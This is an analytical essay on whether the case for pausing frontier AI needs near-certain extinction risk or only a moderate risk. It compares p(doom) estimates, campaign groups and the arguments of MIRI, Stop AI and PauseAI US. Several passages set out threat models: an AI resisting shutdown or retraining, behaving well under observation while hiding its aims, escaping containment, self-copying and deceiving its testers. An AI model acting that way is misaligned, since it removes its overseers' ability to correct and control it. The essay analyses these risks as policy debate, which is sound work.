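# Does the case for pausing AI need near-certain doom, or only a moderate risk?

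## The campaign groups and what an estimate of extinction risk measures

Campaigners who want to halt frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and the training of their successors) disagree about how likely catastrophe must be to justify a halt. Some argue that extinction is the expected result of building superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. Others think even a five or ten percent risk is intolerable.

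The near-certainty case for stopping AI development is based on the expectation that AI will cause extinction. Its best-known statement is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and the founders of the protest group Stop AI took a similar view. The moderate-risk case, which Holly Elmore of PauseAI US makes, is based on a smaller risk of extinction. Either case could support a pause, which would halt the training of more capable frontier AI until developers meet stated conditions, or a permanent ban, which would have no conditions for lifting it.

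### The groups

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht two months later. PauseAI took up the idea and has grown into a federation of national and local groups. PauseAI Global (2026), which coordinates them, writes in its charter that it is "not asking for AI development to stop permanently" but wants binding international safety standards in place before development continues.

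PauseAI US shares PauseAI's aim but is a separate organisation. According to the legal details that PauseAI publishes, it is a California nonprofit registered in January 2024. Elmore, a former animal welfare activist, runs it. It campaigns for an international treaty to pause frontier AI, and expects to have most of its effect by making milder safety measures easier to pass.

In 2026 PauseAI's chief executive emailed supporters to withdraw the organisation's endorsement of the current leadership of PauseAI US. Members of the web forum LessWrong argued over the decision at length under the title *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. PauseAI said it objected to attacks on people's character, which it considers incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence. The dispute does not seem to have been about how likely extinction is, and both organisations still call for a pause.

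Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. According to PauseAI, as reported in Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, they did so because PauseAI's leaders would not let them organise illegal protests. Stop AI expelled Kirchner in late 2025. The group wants a ban on artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans across all kinds of tasks, and its members have repeatedly blocked the doors of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In August 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn became the first person to go to jail for an anti-AI protest, after locking OpenAI's doors, according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026).

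ControlAI was founded in 2023 as an offshoot of Connor Leahy's AI startup Conjecture. It lobbies lawmakers and holds no demonstrations. According to Transformer, its most notable success is a statement on extinction risk signed by British MPs and peers. The near-certainty case comes mainly from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation founded by Yudkowsky. MIRI's staff also write policy. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt.

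### What p(doom) leaves open

People in and around these groups often summarize their view in one number, p(doom), which is their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. This number is much vaguer than a measurement, though it sounds like one.

In PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, a collection of figures from well-known people, "doom" usually means AI taking over from humanity, but it can also mean a new bioweapon that kills a large part of the population, a social collapse after a cyberattack, or a nuclear war that AI sets off. The estimate depends on which outcome is meant. The list includes a study by the Forecasting Research Institute in which specialists put the existential risk from AI at 3 percent and the risk of an AI catastrophe at 12 percent. For a campaigner who thinks 5 percent is enough to justify a pause, only the catastrophe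 estimate meets that threshold.

Estimates also depend on the period they cover, and PauseAI admits that people often give none. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, gave one in September 2026, when he put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026). If, for illustration, the risk were exactly 10 percent per decade and stayed constant from year to year, it would add up to about 54 percent by 2100. Two people who agreed completely about the danger could therefore report 10 percent and 54 percent, because one was thinking of the next ten years and the other of the period to 2100.

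A p(doom) may or may not assume that somebody intervenes, which is the most troublesome ambiguity for an argument about a pause. Meindertsma's own entry on the list gives a p(doom) of 40 percent and notes that the remaining 60 percent "consists largely of" the possibility that "we can pause". His figure therefore already includes the chance that his own movement succeeds. It is not his estimate of the baseline risk, which is the probability of catastrophe if development continues without a pause.

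A little arithmetic gives an idea of what that estimate might be. Let *q* be the probability he gives to a successful pause, and assume that every catastrophe he foresees happens in a world without one. Then:

baseline risk = 0.40 / (1 − *q*)

The note gives no value for *q*. If a successful pause makes up 50 of the 60 points, *q* is 0.5 and the baseline risk is 80 percent. At 35 points, a bare majority, the baseline risk is about 62 percent, and at 55 points it is about 89 percent. So quoting Meindertsma's 40 percent as the risk of carrying on understates his view by at least a third.

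The same ambiguity can make a p(doom) that is low because of expected government intervention look like a reason not to intervene. Someone who is confident that governments will step in before superintelligence arrives can truthfully report a p(doom) of two percent, and a minister who hears that number may conclude that there is no need to step in.

Yudkowsky and Soares's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains a different condition. Their claim is about what happens once superintelligence exists, and it leaves open how likely anyone is to build it. A reader might put the chance of extinction at 95 percent once superintelligence exists, but give only even odds that anyone builds it this century. That reader's baseline risk from superintelligence is 0.95 × 0.5, or about 48 percent. Someone with a p(doom) near 50 percent can therefore agree with almost everything in the book.

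### What experts have estimated

These gaps run all through the published estimates. Here are five of them, in order of date.

| Who | When | Outcome | Deadline or condition | Estimate | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers (survey) | 2023 | Very bad outcomes from AI | Varies with the question | Medians of 5–10% | PauseAI |
| 38% of respondents to a 2023 survey | 2023 | "Extremely bad", for example extinction | If AI comes to outperform humans on all tasks | At least 10% | Scher and colleagues |
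| Yoshua Bengio, Turing Award winner | 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None stated | 20% | Scher and colleagues |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | By 2025 | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | None stated | 10–25% | Scher and colleagues |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Above 10% | IBTimes UK |

Hardly any two rows describe the same event over the same period, so it would be a mistake to average them. Another reason not to average them is that experts read each other's figures, and an expert who shifts a guess toward colleagues' published guesses adds no new evidence to the average.

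The 2023 survey figures show what researchers believed three years ago, and the technology has changed a lot since. The medians were between 5 and 10 percent, so at least half of the respondents put the risk at 5 percent or more, which is where some campaigners set their limit. Scher and colleagues go a little further when they write that many experts think the chance of extinction is around 10 percent. "Many" is fair, but on the question they cite, 62 percent of respondents gave a figure below 10 percent, and that question covered extremely bad outcomes in general, with extinction as the example.

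Individuals also change their minds. PauseAI records that Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies modern neural networks, once mentioned a 10 percent risk and later called good outcomes for humanity "kinda 50-50". The two figures are hard to compare, since a future can fail to be good without ending in extinction.

P(doom) estimates still have some value because they can reveal large disagreements about the risk itself. Different definitions can plausibly explain why one expert reports 10 percent and another 30, but not the gap between Yudkowsky, whose estimate is near the top of PauseAI's list, and Yann LeCun, a founder of the field who considers doom less likely than an asteroid strike.

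### Estimate, threshold and message

Even if everyone agreed on a definition and all the figures were estimates of baseline risk, the figures would not settle whether to pause. That also depends on a person's risk threshold, the lowest probability of catastrophe at which they think a pause is justified. Unlike the estimate, which is a belief about what will happen, the threshold is a judgement about how much danger is acceptable, given the drawbacks of a pause and how well it would work. A person has reason to support a pause when their estimate reaches their threshold, so someone who puts the risk at 90 percent and someone who puts it at 10 percent can join the same march if both have a threshold of 5 percent. Someone with an estimate of 40 percent and a threshold of 50 percent would not join them.

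A campaigner who believes extinction is nearly certain would not necessarily drop the demand for a pause if the risk turned out to be ten percent, though people often infer this. MIRI's treaty proposal shows why. Scher and colleagues open with the claim in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and state their own view that developers are not on track to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals people intend, before superintelligence arrives. They decline to defend that view in full, and write that for their policy it is enough that success at alignment is "far from guaranteed".

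Their case for a halt rests on a much smaller number: "A 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable." They compare it with the nuclear industry, where governments impose strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. This puts their threshold at ten percent or lower, though they work for the institute most closely associated with the near-certainty case. The two positions are consistent, since a passenger who would refuse to board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing would also refuse to board one that was sure to crash. Even a passenger who was sure of a crash might well cite only a one-in-ten chance when asked for a reason, because it is easier to get other people to accept.

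A person's threshold is harder to work out from what they do. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 percent is at or above the limit that Scher and colleagues set, yet Anthropic still builds frontier AI. This doesn't show that he would need a risk above 25 percent to accept a treaty, because one company stopping while its rivals continue would not bring about a pause. Scher and colleagues describe the heads of AI companies, so far as they worry about catastrophe at all, as facing a collective action problem, in which each might prefer that everybody stop but see little point in stopping alone.

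Campaigners also choose what figure, if any, to use in their message, and it need not match their estimate or their threshold. PauseAI lists Meindertsma's p(doom) as 40 percent, but ends the same page by telling readers that "However high your p(doom) is, you probably agree" that AI companies should not gamble with everyone's future. This appeal contains no figure, presumably because any figure would put off readers who believe a lower one.

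Sometimes the figure comes from outside the movement. On 16 September 2026, days after Hubinger gave his estimate, protesters gathered outside Downing Street in London to demand tougher controls on advanced AI. IBTimes UK put "10% Chance of Extinction" in the headline. Hubinger, who works for a company that builds advanced AI, had said *greater than* 10 percent, so the headline presented a lower bound as an estimate. Readers also can't tell from this figure what the protesters themselves believed. Some may have put the risk at 90 percent, and others may have come despite putting it at 5 percent.

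## The case for stopping AI because extinction is nearly certain

The machine learning researchers who answered the 2023 survey gave median risks of 5 to 10 percent. Anyone who makes the near-certainty case has to explain why the true figure is around ten times higher. The explanation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers can build superintelligence, and may do so soon.
2. With current methods, they cannot give it the goals they choose or keep it under control.
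3. A superintelligence outside human control would destroy humanity.
4. Therefore nobody should build it.

Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques". Their colleagues make much the same argument in MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 essay written independently of the book. *The Problem* says MIRI's research leaders would put the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" if governments do not intervene aggressively and soon. Yudkowsky's own figure is higher. In *DoomsdAI*, a newspaper profile in DT Next, the reporter recalls Yudkowsky saying when they first met that there was a 99.5 percent chance AI would kill the reporter.

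### Whether superintelligence is coming soon

MIRI sees no reason for AI to stop at human ability. Within a year, programs for the board game Go went from never winning a match against a professional to never losing one, and AlphaGo Zero took three days to go from knowing nothing about the game to playing far better than any human. Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can add computing power by connecting more processors, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain. Once AI can do AI research, each improvement could speed up the next.

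MIRI is less definite about dates. In 2025 it was uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, but would have been moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. In the podcast interview *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), Soares said the timing is hard to predict, just as someone watching early primates could not have told when one lineage would become clever enough to build a civilisation. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to the book, Soares notes that heads of AI companies expect AI researchers better than human ones within one to four years, but says only that he and Yudkowsky do not know these forecasts to be wrong.

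This supports "may be soon", a weaker claim than "will be soon". Lawfare's reviewer says the book spends little time on forecasting. Kelsey Piper, who wrote The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, agrees that building superintelligence would be catastrophic but doubts that it is close. In a 2025 reply to readers, Piper guessed that GPT-6 and its contemporaries would fall well short of superintelligence, and that companies might turn from the largest possible models to the most profitable ones. AI has advanced so quickly since then that the guess deserves less weight today.

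Piper's objection doesn't touch the book's main thesis, which begins with "if". It bears on whether governments have to act now.

### Whether developers could control it

Premise 2 depends on how developers make modern AI. They use a training algorithm that adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can read the resulting numbers and say what the system will aim for in a new situation.

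MIRI compares AI training with evolution. Evolution selected for exactly one thing, reproductive success, yet it produced people who pursue loose proxies for it. For example, the taste for sugar and fat that once led people to good food now leads them to junk food. MIRI expects training to give AI similar proxies, which match what the developers wanted during training but differ from it later.

Alignment researchers call the task of choosing a safe goal for an AI system outer alignment, and the task of getting the system to adopt that goal inner alignment. MIRI thinks inner alignment is the more basic problem. In its view, developers have no way to give a system the goal they choose, so they are not yet in danger of a system faithfully pursuing a badly chosen one.

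Engineers normally deal with such problems by testing and repairing, but MIRI gives two reasons why that would fail here. A system that pursues any goal persistently has a reason to resist shutdown or retraining, since either would make the goal harder to reach. This doesn't require feelings, since a chess program has none and still works around obstacles to winning. Such a system also has a reason to behave well while people are watching and it can't yet overpower them, so good behaviour in tests wouldn't help developers tell a safe system from a dangerous one. Developers can learn from failed experiments on a weak AI, but if an AI capable of taking over failed, nobody would be left to learn from it.

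Many researchers accept the danger but still think they can solve the problem. Jon Bateman raised this when he interviewed Soares, and mentioned people who are trying to read an AI's internal states or supervise it with other systems. These researchers disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares mostly about whether developers' inability to reliably instil the goals they want means they will almost surely fail. The evidence for that inability is fairly good, but concluding that developers will almost surely fail requires a further argument.

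MIRI also argues that most possible goals are incompatible with human survival, so an AI is likely to end up with one that is. But training favours goals that produce behaviour people reward, rather than picking goals at random, and some of those might be compatible with human survival. MIRI's best answer is its analogy with evolution. Natural selection wasn't random either, yet it produced humans who pursue goals other than spreading their genes. It is unclear how well this analogy carries over to AI. Agents in simple video games such as CoinRun have pursued the wrong goal once their surroundings changed, but researchers dispute how far this result applies to large language models.

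### Whether an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone

The argument for premise 3 starts from the claim that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and humans depend on resources that a superintelligence could use for something else. The argument does not assume that the AI would hate people. Soares compares them to ants on a building site. A superintelligence would also have a reason to remove humans because they might build another one with different goals. MIRI adds that self-copying machinery could give off enough heat and waste to make the Earth uninhabitable within months, even if the AI did not regard people as a threat.

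To suggest how unequal a conflict would be, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than ordinary people. They would do about two hundred years of thinking each week. MIRI concedes that waiting for experiments would slow them down, but expects them to find ways to need fewer experiments.

Some economists reason that a superintelligence might keep people alive as trading partners, because under the law of comparative advantage even a party that is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that the law fails when the stronger party gains more by taking over than by trading, as when people got cars and turned many horses into glue.

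A reader of The Argument raised a harder objection, that intelligence is not the same as power. The reader's examples were the mosquito that carries malaria, which survives even though people are vastly cleverer and would be glad to see it extinct, and clever academics, who do not run the country. Another reader answered that people differ little in intelligence, and that a digital mind could run much faster than a brain and make millions of copies of itself.

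The reply works better for the academics than for the mosquito, where the gap in intelligence is enormous. Still, people have wiped out many species without trying, mostly by changing their habitats, and humans need a narrow range of conditions to live. The mosquito example does show that losing control of the planet and going extinct are separate events, so someone could be very confident of the first and much less confident of the second.

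### How much certainty the premises can support

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, used the book's argument to test a method for examining safety decisions. They restate its central claim as four subclaims, all of which have to be true:

| Subclaim | Content |
|---|---|
| Reachable | Current techniques can produce superintelligence |
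| Unaligned | Its goals will not protect human survival |
| Overpowers | It can defeat human oversight and escape containment |
| Irreversible | The first lethal failure is final, and no usable warning comes before it |

If a reader gives each of the four subclaims a probability of 90 percent, assuming the ones before it are true, the probability that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. At 95 percent each, it is about 81 percent. Reaching 99 percent overall requires about 99.75 percent for each subclaim.

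This arithmetic can understate the risk. If a superintelligence has hostile or indifferent goals, "overpowers" may follow almost automatically, in which case 90 percent would be too low for that step. The book's title also assumes the first subclaim, which leaves three. But three subclaims at 90 percent each still give only 73 percent, so near-certainty overall requires near-certainty at every step.

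Barrett and colleagues doubt that the available evidence can support near-certainty about extinction. They put the book's argument in the most uncertain of their four categories, which covers systems with no predecessors and no mature theory. People arguing about such systems have to rely on analogies and theoretical reasoning, and can't check their arguments or conclusions against experience. Barrett and colleagues suspect that nobody could completely dismiss every serious counterargument. But they don't say the book is wrong, and they accept several of its central ideas as true enough to use, including that a powerful misaligned AI would hide its aims until it was confident of winning. Their analysis tries out a method on a simplified version of the book, so calling it a verdict would overstate it.

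Reviewers have complained about the same steps. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, finds the book less coherent than its authors' earlier writing and says they do not fully explain some of their premises. The reviewer in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accuses them of hiding their conclusion in the definition of intelligence. This accusation has some merit, because if "superintelligence" means a machine that would win any contest with humanity, then "overpowers" is true by definition. But "reachable" then becomes harder to defend, since it is no longer obvious that current techniques can produce anything that fits the definition.

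I think the premises make a large risk of extinction plausible, but a reasonable person could accept them and still put the probability well below 90 percent.

### The claim that no such system can ever be safe

Yudkowsky and Soares do not rule out a later solution. MIRI thinks people could in principle build AI without the present defects, though finding out how could take several generations of researchers. It wants a halt until superintelligence "can be made alignable".

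Remmelt Ellen, an organiser with Stop AI, thinks that day will never come. His argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means machinery that can do all the work needed to maintain itself, and it has three steps:

1. Complex machinery that interacts with the world keeps failing in ways its designers did not foresee. If AGI runs much of the economy, some of those failures will be lethal to people.
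2. A control system can correct only the effects that it can detect and predict. The world is too complicated for any control system to track them all.
3. Parts and code vary, and the variants that survive and get copied become more common. Hardware thrives in temperatures and chemicals that kill people, so the machinery gradually reshapes its surroundings to suit itself.

Ellen calls the drift in the third step substrate-needs convergence. On this view, the drift would happen whatever goals the developers gave the AI, so even a perfectly aligned system would eventually kill everyone. That would make alignment research futile, which is why Stop AI wants a permanent ban.

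Stop AI made its own version of the case in October 2024, in a press release for a sit-in at OpenAI's gate. In it, Stop AI first said that experts put the chance of extinction from AGI at 14 to 30 percent. The 14 percent figure came from the 2023 survey, where it was the mean answer to a question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within a hundred years. A minority of very high answers pulled up that mean, and the median was about 5 percent. The 30 percent figure was the median of a smaller survey with a self-selected sample. Ellen himself objected to combining the two figures into a range.

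The release then put the probability above 99 percent. The polls don't support this figure, and if it is right, most of the experts polled are badly wrong. Stop AI justified it by saying that nobody can prove, by experiment or mathematics, that an AGI will never want something that leads to extinction. Nobody can prove that a particular dam will never fail either, but that doesn't make its failure 99 percent likely. Ellen acknowledged the gap in the reasoning and offered his three steps to fill it.

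Those steps depend heavily on the word "eventually". Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is a constant 14.4 percent per century, the survey's mean. The chance of surviving *n* centuries is then 0.856ⁿ, which drops below 1 percent after about thirty centuries. The gap between the polled experts and Stop AI could therefore come entirely from the periods they had in mind, one century for the experts and three thousand years for Stop AI.

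That calculation works only if the annual risk stays constant or doesn't shrink too fast. If the risk were 1 percent in the first year and fell by a tenth each year, the total risk would level off at just under 10 percent, however many years passed.

Critics of Ellen's argument therefore ask why the failure rate would not fall. Semiconductor factories are complicated and largely automated, yet their failures do not build up until everyone inside is dead, because people and machines notice errors and fix them. Ellen has a good reply, which is that a factory depends on living workers and on a human economy that supplies it, so it cannot become too deadly and keep running. Machinery that maintains itself would not have that constraint.

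Another critic suggested that a capable AI would work to reduce its own failures, perhaps by dividing control among many independent systems so that the others could contain any that failed. Ellen answers that no system can correct effects it cannot track, and that some effects will always escape. This may well be true, but his argument does not justify a figure of 99 percent without a reason to think that lethal failures in particular must escape control. A control system that misses some effects can still catch the lethal ones. Rice's theorem, which came up in the debate, states that no general procedure can decide how every possible program will behave, but engineers can still verify particular programs. Ellen has said that the argument he relies on is formal reasoning, not a mathematical proof, and in 2024 a model in mathematical notation was still in preparation.

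### What else a pause requires

If the first three premises are true, nobody who wants humanity to survive should build superintelligence. But Barrett and colleagues point out that the case for governments pausing frontier AI needs two further claims, which the book argues "far less fully": that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe, and that governments must enact it now.

Instead of stopping AI, governments could license its development, build up defences, or run a single international project so that nobody has to race. Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft treaty, reject these options because nobody, including regulators, knows how to align a superintelligence. This is a strong objection to any plan that ends with somebody building one, but a weaker objection to a licensing system that refuses dangerous projects, which might itself amount to a halt.

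It also matters which countries stop. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Someone certain that superintelligence means extinction could therefore still think a national pause nearly useless.

The word "soon" in the first premise matters for the second claim. If superintelligence were fifty years away, governments could accept everything the book says about control and extinction and still wait. Scher and colleagues give a reason not to wait that doesn't depend on a short timeline. The longer governments delay, the more likely it is that powerful chips will spread and that new suppliers will make chip production harder to track, which would make a treaty harder to verify. Barrett and colleagues note that a country could later leave a treaty, and that a country that stays out could later join.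 But joining later won't be possible if somebody builds a lethal superintelligence in the meantime, which is a reason to err on the side of acting early.

Ellen's version supports a pause even less directly. If no system can ever be safe, developers could never honestly meet the conditions for lifting a pause. His argument therefore leads to a permanent ban, while the book's leads to a halt until somebody solves the problem.

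### What near-certainty would add

Near-certainty would still change the decision, mainly by removing the benefits of superintelligence from the comparison. Let *p* be the probability of extinction if somebody builds it, *L* the loss if that happens, and *B* the benefit if it doesn't. On a simple expected-value calculation, building is worthwhile only if:

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *L*

If the risk of extinction is 5 percent, the benefit of building superintelligence has to be more than one nineteenth of the loss to justify building it. An optimist who expects superintelligence to end disease and poverty might well accept that risk. At 95 percent, when people would probably not survive to receive the benefit, it has to be more than nineteen times the loss, and at 99 percent more than ninety-nine times.

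Even if superintelligence would almost certainly cause extinction, a pause would have drawbacks, because it would also hold back less capable AI. Soares thinks people could keep chatbots, self-driving cars and specialised medical AI. But nobody knows exactly where the danger begins, so the treaty he and Yudkowsky propose would also forbid work that materially advances toward superintelligence. Some of that work might have been harmless and useful. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a cancer cure delayed by many years.

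Near-certainty would also make it easier for countries to cooperate, because a state that built a misaligned superintelligence would die with everyone else. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher contrasts this with cheating on a nuclear treaty, which gets a state a weapon. Yudkowsky and Soares argue similarly in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a supplement to their book. They concede that some state might be "reckless enough" to proceed if it saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, but they think no state would proceed if it understood that the result would be suicide.

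This advantage depends on what governments believe. If extinction were certain but one government put the risk at 5 percent, that government would still be tempted to race. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this possibility, so they also want monitoring and enforcement.

Soares thinks stopping AI would be justified even if the risk were far lower than he believes. In the interview with Bateman, he discussed researchers who put the chance of death at 25 or 30 percent. He thought their figures too low but still called them "insane numbers", and said that nobody would keep a bridge open if it had a 25 percent chance of collapsing. Yudkowsky was not part of that interview, but the supplement he wrote with Soares calls the 5 percent gamble reckless, which suggests that he would refuse it too. The supplement does not argue for a threshold.

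Ellen has a fallback of the same kind. He holds that nobody should develop AGI unless someone can show that the long-term risk is below some very small percentage. This precautionary argument does not depend on his argument for a 99 percent risk.

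## The case for a pause at five or ten percent risk

Ellen uses a precautionary argument only as a fallback, but Holly Elmore of PauseAI US rests her whole case on precaution. In *Cutting AI Safety down to size* (2024), she wrote that a 5 percent chance of extinction or catastrophe "seems more than enough" to justify trying to get AI paused. She thinks that distinguishing between higher probabilities has its uses but rarely changes what anyone should do.

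Elmore's account of the danger begins with the many delicate balances society depends on, rather than with a superintelligence that overpowers everyone. Some of these balances have gone unnoticed because nobody has ever been able to upset them. She argues that a more powerful intelligence would disrupt many of them at once. The harms would arrive at different speeds, and some, such as deepfakes, are already here. She also expects accidents, because a model might hide its goals during training or follow malicious or merely foolish instructions. The more capable the model, the worse the accident could be, and the worst could cripple civilisation or kill everyone.

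Elmore's argument from this danger to a pause relies on three value judgements: society may forbid a dangerous activity without proof that harm will follow, the people who want to carry out the activity must show that it is safe, and harms short of extinction, such as mass unemployment, also count as reasons to intervene. Someone could therefore accept everything Elmore says about AI and still reject all three.

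The third premise makes Elmore's threshold easier to reach, but also vaguer, because "catastrophe" can mean many things. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a study in which experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The study counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, and a single hurricane can do that much damage. Few people would halt an industry over a 5 percent chance of losses on that scale. Her threshold is much easier to defend if it covers only what she calls the worst outcomes: extinction, the collapse of society, and suffering on a vast scale.

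### Elmore's own estimates

Elmore's threshold is low, but her estimate of the risk is high. She has given figures for three dates:

| Date | Worst outcomes | Things turn out fine |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20–40% | Not stated |
| November 2024 | About 60% | 10–15% |
| Mid-2026 | 50–60% | 15–20% |

For 2023 she put a further 40 to 50 percent on very bad but not existential outcomes, such as authoritarian rule through AI. The 2024 figures leave 25 to 30 percent for such outcomes.

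Elmore does not treat these numbers as measurements. She said her estimate rose to 60 percent partly because of politics and advances in AI, but mainly because she had felt scared and powerless every day for a year. The increase is therefore weak evidence about AI itself. This does not undermine her argument, since 20 percent and 60 percent are both far above 5 percent.

The 2026 figures come from an interview with the podcast host Liron Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. Elmore told him that she doesn't really think in terms of p(doom), and that the risk is "intolerable" even if disaster is not the likelier outcome. She also said she thinks PauseAI US and MIRI share the view that an attempt to build superintelligence now would almost certainly go very badly, which is close to the thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That view is consistent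 with an overall estimate of 50 to 60 percent if there is a fair chance that nobody makes the attempt.

The ten percent threshold that often appears in this argument comes from people such as Scher and colleagues at MIRI, not from Elmore. PauseAI US tends to quote higher numbers, as estimates of the risk rather than as thresholds. On its volunteering-site profile, it says surveys of AI researchers put the chance of extinction at 1 in 6. Its organising director, Felix De Simone, told a rally at the US Capitol in April 2026 that AI executives admit to a "double-digit percentage chance" of destroying humanity. In that speech, *A future worth fighting for*, he compared their work to launching astronauts on rockets with a 20 percent chance of blowing up.

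One in six is a little above the mean answer in the 2023 survey. Under Elmore's threshold, the group could instead quote the median of about 5 percent and still barely have a case for a pause.

### The burden of proof

In early 2024 Elmore complained about an assumption she finds common in the technology world, that developers have a right to build whatever they want and that stopping them takes a huge, compelling reason. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she says governments should instead tell developers to stop, work out whether the technology is safe, and only then let them continue. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, she said the most basic reason for a pause is that "we don't know what we're doing".

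Elmore concludes from the absence of proof only that developers should not go ahead yet, whereas Stop AI, in its 2024 press release, took it as a sign that extinction is nearly certain. Elmore's reasoning is like that of an aviation authority, which can ground a new aircraft whose maker has not finished the tests without believing that it will crash.

Many others put the burden of proof on developers. In October 2025, more than a thousand experts and public figures signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do so safely, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, asks for proof of safety in advance, as regulators do for medicines, aircraft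 and nuclear plants.

An obvious objection is that nobody can prove a general-purpose technology safe, so requiring proof amounts to a permanent ban. Russell partly agrees. In a 2024 talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he said that "safe" is too general to define. He would instead have developers prove that their systems will not cross certain red lines, such as copying themselves without permission or breaking into other computers. Companies reply that they can't say even this with high confidence. Russell blames the kind of technology they chose, and compares them to an aviation industry that bred giant birds to carry passengers and then complained that the regulator wanted evidence that the birds would not eat them.

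How long a pause lasts depends on the standard of proof for ending it. PauseAI's *FAQ* calls for a ban on more powerful general AI until people know how to build "provably safe" systems and have them under democratic control. A scientific consensus on safety is a weaker requirement than proof, and developers might meet it decades earlier, or meet it even if they could never prove safety.

Physicists have faced demands of this sort twice, with different results. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, some people feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays had been causing more violent collisions for billions of years without harm. The earlier case was the first nuclear test, in 1945. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) recounts how three Manhattan Project physicists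 examined whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They found it very unlikely, but ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". The project had gone ahead with the test without that further work.

The physicist Arthur Compton put the odds of that disaster at slightly less than one in three million. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants AI companies to calculate the equivalent probability that humans lose control of a superintelligence. He calls this probability the Compton constant. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'", he said in *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*.

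The companies seem unable to do the calculation at present. No superintelligence has ever existed, so AI has no equivalent of the cosmic rays. Häggström argues that the companies' safety tests can't supply the missing evidence. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and he shares MIRI's worry that a capable model could deceive its testers. A model that is good at manipulation might also endanger the testers before anyone has established that it is safe to test. If he is right, developers cannot meet the burden of proof now. Whether they should have to is a question of values, and Elmore thinks her own field has answered it wrongly.

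### Whether libertarian values explain the demand for near-certainty

Elmore suspects that politics explains why some AI safety thinkers put the risk of catastrophe at 90 percent or more. Many of them, she says, are libertarians who believe that technology is progress and that governments should leave developers alone. Because they also believe AI is dangerous, she thinks they need it to be a unique exception, so their estimates rise until catastrophe looks guaranteed. She calls this theory her "headcanon", meaning a story she finds convincing but has not tried to prove. Elmore does not share those politics and says this leaves her free to act on a lower estimate, which she thinks is more realistic.

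A commenter called det agreed with her main ideas but did not recognise this picture of the field. In det's experience, people in AI safety very often say that even a 1, 5 or 10 percent chance justifies taking the risk very seriously. Det gave three examples:

- Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, had written that a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe within his lifetime was enough to justify the main priorities of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources.
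- The philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from AI at 10 percent in his book *The Precipice*.
- The blogger Scott Alexander, who is sympathetic to libertarianism, put it at 20 to 25 percent in 2023.

Det also searched for anyone who argued on libertarian grounds that a 10 to 25 percent risk would not be worth addressing. Det found nobody, but searched for only a few minutes.

Elmore answered that a wider definition of the AI safety community will include more people with low estimates, but she said that even they mostly assume only an existential risk could justify intervening, whether or not they say so. Det asked for examples, and the two disagreed about an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Elmore remembered it as defending technology in general and making an exception for AI. Det quoted a passage that suggested otherwise, and Elmore, who did not want to reread the essay, took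 det's word for it. Nanda added that he wrote his own piece because he kept seeing people argue for "a far stronger claim than necessary", which gives Elmore some support.

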